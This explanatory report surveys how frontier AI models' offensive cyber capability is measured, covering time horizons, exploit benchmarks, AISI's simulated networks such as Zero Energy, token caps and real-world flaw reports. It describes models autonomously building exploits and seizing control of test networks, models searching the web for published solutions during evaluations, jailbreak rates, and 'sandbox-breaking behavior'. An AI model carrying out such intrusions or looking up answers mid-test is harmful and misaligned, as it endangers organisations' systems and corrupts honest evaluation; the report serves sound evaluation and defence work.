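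The recent growth rates for hacking and software tasks are close, but they aren't independent measurements, because both series test many of the same models and METR's suite contains some cybersecurity tasks. If hacking skill comes mostly from general skill at programming and reasoning, the two rates should be similar.

The horizons themselves differ more. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, nearly four times its 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. In mid-2025, Peters had found hacking horizons about a tenth as long as METR's software horizons. He suggested this was because one wrong step can ruin an attack and leave little sign of why, whereas programmers get more chances to debug. The human completion times he used were also unusually short, which alone could explain much of the gap he found.

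METR's exponential trend fits its data very well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) quotes an R² of 0.98 for it (where 1 is a perfect fit), before offering a competing hypothesis. METR also found that exponential growth fits the data much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes a year. But a good fit to past models is compatible with several future trends, so it can't show which one to expect.

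Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but question whether equal steps on the plot represent equal improvements. They estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

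If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, models may have moved through it quickly, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an artefact. In the same paper, though, Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and got almost exactly METR's curve, so the steady growth in METR's data doesn't depend on the conversion.

### Whose hours?

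How long a task takes an expert depends on which expert is timed. For the hardest contest puzzles, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one, so his times come from some of the fastest hackers in the world working together. In reply to a commenter, he agreed that this could explain much of why his horizons were so low. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without context, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the system. A tester who has worked on Harrow's booking website for years might find a flaw in an hour that would take a newcomer an afternoon.

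An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If contest winners are three times as fast as ordinary professionals, Peters's six-minute horizon should be eighteen minutes, but it still doubles every five months. Errors that grow with task length do distort the doubling time. If researchers overestimate long tasks more than short ones, so that their estimates are proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.2, a real doubling time of six months will look like five. Peters's study probably had the opposite bias, since he took contest times for the longest tasks and worked through some of the shortest himself. That would have made growth look slower than it was.

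METR has studied this kind of error most closely. Repeated timings in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggest that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable timing, 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths recorded for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, because a task can rank among the longest either by being long or by being overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

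Such a correction would matter more for a short record, and AISI's 4.7-month trend covers only three or four doublings. If the newest model's horizon is 30% lower than estimated and the older ones are right, a simple calculation from the first and last points gives a doubling time of about five and a half months. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

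The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimates, sometimes counterintuitively. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The failures had made the curve flatter, so it reached 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction for a single model.

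### Puzzles the models may have seen before

Public hacking contests have public solutions. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of his tasks had been in the models' training data, and he caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access. The university contests in his collection run from 2011 to 2023, so GPT-2 cannot have seen the later ones, while a model from 2025 may have seen all of them. This contamination would inflate the trend as well as the scores. Lyptus kept these datasets, and its better timings from professionals don't correct for contamination.

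METR can test for contamination because it keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that this drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change one model's result, rather than contamination. Nearly all of it came from a few machine-learning problems of a type at which Opus 4.6 is generally strong, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

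### What the token cap does

AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task, and Lyptus allowed two million in its main tests. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

The 10.5-hour estimate is uncertain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model got a second try as well as more tokens, so some of the gain may be luck. The summary also gives the longest task as 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the tasks tested.

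*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) avoids the second-try problem by using finished runs to calculate what the score would have been if each run had stopped at a lower budget. On Cybench, a contest collection that Peters and Lyptus also used, success rose with spending, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. On a defensive benchmark, extra spending made no meaningful difference. On AISI's simulated networks, going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau observed.

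A token cap makes sense for comparing models from different years on equal terms. AISI says that without one, the newest models succeed so often on its narrow tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. But the cap also changes what the trend measures, because a new model can do better under it either by finding better attacks or by wasting fewer tokens on the same attack.

The cap probably hides some of the growth, because newer models benefit more from large budgets. If a budget of ten million tokens had not helped the 2024 models in Lyptus's study at all, but had helped the newest as much as it helped GPT-5.3 Codex, the doubling time since 2024 would be about four months instead of 5.7. Older models would surely have gained something, so four months exaggerates the effect, but Lyptus also believes that its figures underestimate the rate of progress. The uncapped horizon matters more to defenders,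 because a well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

### Too few long tasks

Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

A logistic curve's position can be pinned down only if the model fails some tasks. If a model passes every task, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data well, one of 200 hours fits slightly better, and nothing in the data sets an upper limit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did fail some shorter tasks, so AISI could still fit a curve, but the upper error bars are very wide. The two models are clearly above the old trend, but the data don't show how far above, so a new doubling time that included them would not mean much.

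METR has more long tasks but ran into the same limit. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Four months later, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's plot as ending at 16 hours.

These AISI and METR figures date from May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "unrelenting progress" since then in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published that December. Measuring the time horizons of the newest models would require building a new set of much longer tasks and timing human experts on them. If three experts attempted each of thirty 40-hour tasks, that alone would take 3,600 hours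 of skilled labour.

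## How well can AI systems turn software flaws into working attacks?

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, but not what it could do to a particular browser or operating system. Exploit benchmarks measure that more directly, and models have reached or come close to the maximum score on several of them within months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in September 2026 the model got a perfect score on a demanding test built from old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 39% on a similar test whose flaws were too recent for it to have read about.

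### Contest puzzles

Cybench, from 2024, consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level hacking contests. A model must retrieve the flag in each task without hints. Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks ten times each on Mythos Preview, and the model solved every task every time (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models.

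OpenAI's own collection of puzzles stayed useful for only a little longer. Parameter's *OpenAI warns new AI models could enable zero-day exploits and complex cyberattacks* reported that the company's best score rose from 27% to 76% in the three months to November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the collection because it was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them.

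AISI sorts its puzzles into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. A model's score is its average success rate over several runs. AISI caps each run at 2.5 million tokens on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones. No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

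### Crashing real software

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 old flaws from real open-source projects, rather than on puzzles designed to have a solution. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the patched version, which is a rough check that the model triggered the right flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic reported single-attempt scores of 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

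CVE-Bench has 40 web applications similar to Harrow Freight's booking site, each with a known exploitable flaw. A model succeeds if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading private files or gaining higher privileges. OpenAI runs 34 of the applications and withholds the source code and the description of the flaw, so the model has to find a way in on its own, as an outsider would. OpenAI has also retired this test as saturated.

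### Used up at 83%

Epoch AI suspects that better models can score only slightly higher than Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym. About 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so even a perfect hacker would score only about 95%. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When a crash through any flaw counts, leading models succeed at least 95% of the time. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be crashes through the wrong flaw, caused more by unclear instructions than by a lack of skill.

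Grading matters more as scores approach the maximum. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 67% to 74%, a change nearly half the size of the original gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On Cybench, the company found that its grader had marked some correct solutions as wrong. OpenAI had similar trouble with SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser-engine flaws, because the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause. OpenAI now has an AI agent audit each attempt.

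A test can therefore saturate well below 100%. If only a share c of the tasks have a solution that the grader will accept, a model that scores s has solved s/c of the solvable tasks. People usually don't know c when a benchmark comes out. They learn it later by examining the tasks that every model keeps failing.

### From a crash to control

A crash shows that a flaw is real and reachable but, as Cheng and colleagues point out, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets beyond the crash. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript code in Chrome and Edge. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch and some debugging tools, but no input that triggers the flaw.

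The model then tries to demonstrate 16 capabilities, ranked in five tiers. In the lowest two tiers, it reaches the faulty code and triggers the fault. In the next two, it gains control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such faults, and then access to memory outside it. In the top tier, the model runs code of its choice. For the higher tiers, automatic checks replay the exploit with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that depends on one particular layout fails.

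In May 2026, every model that Cheng and colleagues report on could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably get out. It reached the top of the ladder on 21 of the 41 flaws, and the other models never did with the standard scaffold. (One entry on the public leaderboard managed it twice with a proprietary scaffold.)

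Mythos Preview's exploit for one V8 flaw from 2023 particularly impressed Lee. The published exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, whereas Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Reliability is valuable to attackers because they may get only one try at a target. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

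ExploitGym covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench and gives no credit for partial progress. Researchers at three American universities and a Max Planck institute in Germany built it from 898 patched flaws in ordinary open-source programs, V8 and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. ExploitGym also gives the model more help, including an input that already triggers the flaw. To succeed, the model must run unauthorised code on a separate target and retrieve a freshly generated secret. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw.

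With a two-hour limit and several standard protections turned off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Including the times they got in through a flaw other than the one being tested, the totals were 36 and 226. The benchmark excludes those extra successes because it tests whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but they would still be useful to an attacker.

ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of its flaws can be exploited to run code with the protections off. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes, or 17.5% of all tasks, were about 27% of the tasks that could be solved.

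### The newest models

The table combines Cheng and colleagues' May results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with results OpenAI published in September. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model for hacking before Astra.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Top tier on none of 41 flaws | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Top tier on 21 of 41 flaws | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
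| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

The ExploitBench percentages include partial credit, so Opus 5's 70% doesn't mean it beat Mythos Preview's count of 21 flaws. The ExploitGym scores also come from runs with different time limits. Mythos Preview had two hours, while OpenAI refers to a six-hour limit that it lifted for its own two models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so much of the rise from 17.5% to 28.4% may come from extra time. If the 65% ceiling still applies, Astra has completed about two thirds of the ExploitGym tasks that are possible.

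These results compare only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because OpenAI's table has no cybersecurity scores for Google's Gemini. Both companies place Claude Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on exploit tests.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the result. The scoring also pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them reaches the top tier. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, the same one from 2023 for which Mythos Preview had built its unusually reliable exploit. Astra instead recalled a different published flaw in V8 and exploited that one.

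OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says the benchmark's 300-turn limit held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, so Astra's score was about three to seven times Sol's. During the tests, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

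Memory can't explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer test includes attacks on official releases of Chrome as well as on V8 alone, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution at all. Still, 39% is the better guide to what Astra could do with a newly public flaw, which is the situation Harrow faces whenever a patch comes out.

Models couldn't rely on old solutions for SRE-Bench either, because its 262 compiled programs all derive from 19 that its makers wrote privately. The model has to work out what each program does without the source code, a skill attackers need for most commercial software. Astra solved 88.0% of the programs in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Instead, it kept failing on the same programs, nearly all of which Astra solved.

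Anthropic used a different test for its November model, Mythos 5.2, which measured how many published flaws the model could rediscover. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The test did not measure whether the models could exploit the flaws, and either model may have read about some of the flaws in training. Prices have also fallen. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

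### Fifteen tests on one scale

Because the tests saturate at different times, no single one can track progress for long. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index of cyber capability, adapting the method behind its general index of AI progress. The calculation resembles the one for time horizons, except that a task's difficulty comes from how models score on it instead of how long it takes a person. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

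score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Models don't have to take every test, as long as there is enough overlap between the tests they do take. Easy tests connect the oldest models to those in the middle, and hard tests connect those in the middle to the newest. If Epoch AI thinks the highest achievable score on a test is below 100%, it rescales the scores before the search. The units of ability are arbitrary, so Epoch AI draws a straight line through the results since early 2025 and expresses each model's distance above it in months of ordinary progress.

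Both models were probably ahead of the trend, Mythos Preview by about 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 by about 3 months (1 to 5 months). Because they came out within weeks of each other, the central estimates put Mythos Preview three or four months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5, but the intervals are wide enough that the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

A single number for each model makes sense only if the tests measure roughly the same skill. The index mixes contest puzzles, web attacks, browser exploits and one defensive test, in which the model writes rules for detecting intruders. A model that was excellent at exploits but ordinary at everything else would rank differently depending on which tests were included. Anthropic found this problem in its own version of Epoch AI's general index, where another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos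 Preview's lead look larger or smaller. In the cyber index, much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's test on smart contracts.

Epoch AI also had to use published scores from companies and institutes that set up their tests differently. Most count one attempt, but the smart-contract test counts the best of eight. The assumed ceilings matter less, since the results hardly change for any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more. The assumption that progress follows a straight line may matter more, because if progress was already speeding up before April 2026, some of those seven months reflect a faster trend rather than a special jump by Mythos Preview.

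### Why GPT-5.5 looked like an equal

The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April was much better at hacking than both GPT-5.5 and an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before its training was complete. This became clear only when AISI and others tested the April version. Many people who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 that spring concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking, but some of them were relying on tests of the early checkpoint. Epoch AI agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to that checkpoint.

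Saturated tests also hid the difference. For example, on a scale like Epoch AI's, two models with abilities of 4 and 6 would score 95% and 99% on an easy test with a difficulty of 1 and a steepness of 1, so they would look nearly equal. On a hard test with a difficulty of 6 and the same steepness, they would score 12% and 50%. The early comparisons relied on easy tests because ExploitBench and ExploitGym didn't come out until after Mythos Preview's launch. About four months after ExploitBench came out, Astra got a perfect score on it, so it is now saturated too.

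### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests start with a flaw that somebody else has found and described. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench, reported that September, comes closer to what an attacker has to do because the model gets the source code and has to find a flaw as well as exploit it. All but one of the flaws in its 22 targets were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra succeeded on four of the five runtimes (programs that run other programs' code) but only five of the fourteen parsers, which read files.

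The people who build a benchmark choose its targets, but an attacker has to decide which of Harrow's machines, and which of the flaws in them, are worth several days' work. Anthropic's test on old Firefox flaws requires a little of this judgment, because the model gets 50 groups of crashes and has to work out which could lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview nearly always settled on the same two flaws, whichever group it started from. Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed those two. Judging from a few transcripts, Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 also recognised them as the most promising but wasted effort on them because it couldn't exploit them.

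None of the main exploit benchmarks penalises a model for being detected. Irregular has a separate set of short challenges that includes evasion (avoiding detection). Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. Irregular had measured 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra was barely better at evasion despite being much better at building exploits. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so a few different results could change the evasion figure a lot.

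## Can AI systems break into whole networks on their own?

An exploit puts an attacker on one machine. To copy Harrow Freight's contracts and lock its schedules, the attacker still has to get from that machine to the others. AISI builds its cyber ranges to test whether a model can do that without human help. In April 2026 a model did this for the first time, on a small and weakly defended network. By December two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed, though no security staff were there to stop them.

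### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 12 hours for the longest of AISI's narrow tasks. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so a run that stalls halfway still gets a partial score. AISI had only two ranges at the time, so it did not try to calculate a time horizon from them.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, and Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. Mythos Preview's other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete runs.

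AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Ten runs is a small sample. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least three more runs than the older one more than 10% of the time by chance. A small improvement on each step can also double the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six.

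Cooling Tower imitates an industrial plant, combining ordinary IT with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The early checkpoint never finished it, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial controls. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten runs. AISI concluded that capability can jump between two versions of the same model. A developer that tests a model before training ends may therefore underestimate how capable the released version is.

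### Why a bigger budget raises the score

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each run of The Last Ones. The average number of steps Mythos Preview completed was still rising at that limit, and AISI expects that it would have completed more with a higher one.

No model can read 100 million tokens at once, so when the record of a run gets too long, the scaffold usually replaces the older part with a summary the model has written (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The token total grows quickly because it includes everything the model reads, and an agent normally rereads its record before every command. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, 100 million tokens are enough for about a thousand commands, or slightly less than one for each minute of the expert's 20 hours.

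With more commands, an agent can try a second route after the first one fails, or repair a tool that didn't work. One long run may also be a better use of tokens than several short ones. In tests on software, mathematics and medicine, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped most with standalone questions and least with tasks in which the model's work builds up in a persistent environment. They did not include hacking in that comparison, but work inside a partly compromised network clearly builds up in this way, and an agent that starts again loses the passwords and access it had gained.

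The token results are also the reason to treat any score on a range as a lower bound. A run that reaches the goal after 60 million tokens still counts as a success at 100 million, so the share of successful runs can rise or stay level as the token budget grows, but it can't fall. With a budget above 100 million, the same runs would therefore have scored at least as high. This also applies to the average number of steps completed, because a completed step stays completed.

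This is a lower bound on what the model could do to that particular network. A network with better defences might stop the same model completely, however many tokens it used. The success rate over ten runs can also easily be higher than the model's true rate by chance.

McFadyen and colleagues add that a flattening curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a time limit or a scaffold that manages the model's memory badly can also flatten it. They also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. They recommend publishing the whole curve, since results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do and results at small budgets indicate what almost anyone could do.

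### Zero Energy

In April AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of the design, which AISI developed with the American security company SpecterOps. The network has separate parts for general business, running the network and research, each with its own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, machines sign or encrypt their internal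 traffic, and endpoint protection software automatically looks for malicious activity on each machine. The models started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for it. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

The builders of AISI's earlier ranges planted a route through them, so they knew the ranges could be solved. Zero Energy's builders tried to leave no way in, and experts reviewed the design for weaknesses. Nobody knew beforehand whether it could be solved, just as someone attacking a real company doesn't know whether there is a way in.

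GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short), and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to some news coverage that contrasted the five hours with the five months of construction, because this compares passing a test with building it. A fair comparison would use human attackers' time on Zero Energy, which AISI has not published.

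A token cap can hide much of what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. At that price, the $50 run would have used roughly 22 million. If AISI had capped the runs at 10 million tokens, as it did for some older models on The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero out of twelve. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero may also understate its ability, and Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

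AISI also saw the models work in ways it had not seen in its ranges before. According to Zorz, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. An attacker can get through much of a planted route by trying known techniques until one works, but those techniques fail against a well-configured service, so the attacker has to work out something new.

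OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can do either of two things without human help: (1) build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened, critical systems in the real world, or (2) devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI judged that the Zero Energy results support this rating. The results fit the second criterion closely but are much weaker evidence for the first, which concerns many real systems.

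### What twelve out of twelve means

A perfect score on one network is evidence that a model can reliably break into that network, though a model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Its performance on other networks is more uncertain. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of software tasks, a model usually either passed every attempt at a given task or failed every one. If network attacks are similar, we should expect all-or-nothing results from a single range, and twelve runs on Zero Energy provide much less information than one run on each of twelve different networks would.

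For the same reason, the jump from never succeeding to always succeeding doesn't measure how much more capable the newer model is. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra about two months later, in September, but a modest improvement could have been enough if Sol was only just failing. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. Its published Zero Energy results cover only three models, all from OpenAI. Testing Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, or the Astra models on The Last Ones, would help relate results on the two ranges.

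Irregular's FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, also has no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level. The results may differ from those on Zero Energy because a company network gives an attacker more places to look. It contains many machines and settings, and the attacker needs only one workable route through them, while a challenge built on a single product offers only that product's flaws.

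Still, the result surprised AISI, which had already raised its forecasts several times during the year. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP carried by Geo News, described the institute as caught off guard by the speed of progress. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

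### The set-up error and other test conditions

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, though an attacker can keep rewording a request.

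Zorz quotes AISI as explaining that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login, but in effect they began with a foothold inside. The test is therefore good evidence that they can get from a foothold to full control of a well-built network, but poor evidence that they can break into one from outside.

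How much this matters depends on how hard the foothold is to get. At Harrow, a clerk's stolen password would give an attacker a better foothold than the models had. Companies also often make configuration mistakes, and the experts who built and reviewed the range missed this one. But the models might have failed without it. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests from outside and inside the network.

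AISI also left out some of the protections that a careful company would have. It turned off a set of Windows features that help isolate stored credentials from the rest of the machine, because they did not work well inside the simulation. Those features could have mattered, because the models proved their control of the research systems by recovering a stored form of an administrator's password. Nobody can tell from these runs whether the features would have stopped or slowed the models. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a model could have succeeded through a flaw that a fully updated network would no longer have.

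The simulated network is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old systems. Zorz quotes AISI's remark that such a network "is unusual today", since most organisations rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. A model's success against Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that it could take over the more common kind of network. A real network may not be harder to take over, though. A larger network is more confusing to navigate, but it also has more ways in. Harrow's lorry schedules, for example, probably run on software that no expert has ever reviewed.

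Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, so they could not look up a technique or download a tool. No human guided them, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a skilled attacker. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, and Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair if the network stays the same, but adding people who respond to an attack could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

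### What if somebody is watching?

In April, AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and it said it planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. The Zero Energy range has automated endpoint protection, and both Astra models reached their goal despite it. But the range has no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's network for signs of attack) and no human or AI system that responds to intrusions. AISI's runs therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after being detected, or do lasting damage to a live network.

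Even a fairly weak defender could greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then cut the attacker off. Only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would still succeed, and the newer Mythos checkpoint's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. If the chance of detection were 1% per step, 72% would still succeed. These figures assume that the model doesn't change how it attacks. A model that needed to avoid detection might choose less conspicuous steps, though this would take more time and tokens.

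There is little evidence on how stealthy the models can be. If a model set off alarms on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, that would not show it was unable to avoid detection, because neither test penalises setting off alarms.

An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. A firm of two hundred people like Harrow is unlikely to have anyone watching its network at night. An attack that began at six in the evening and matched GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would be over before midnight. One of median length would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, when staff might only just be opening the first alert. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is longer than a night, but an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would finish by Sunday lunchtime.

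## How much of this shows up in real software and real attacks?

Tests on simulated networks and old flaws matter because they may predict what happens to the software people use and the companies that run it. So far, AI has had a more visible effect on software than on attacks. Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates since the spring of 2026, with a lot of help from AI. AI-assisted attacks did not rise markedly until that autumn, and nearly all the known ones used familiar kinds of weaknesses.

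### The jump in reported flaws

Most serious software flaws get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Epoch AI counted the entries rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations to see what happened when companies began using Mythos Preview on their own software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the figures to rise further because flaws often enter the catalogue some time after their discovery.

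Individual companies describe similar jumps. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it had found in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though all the flaws were of known kinds.

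The model was much less useful for curl, a code library that other programs use to transfer data. It found one low-severity flaw and raised several false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

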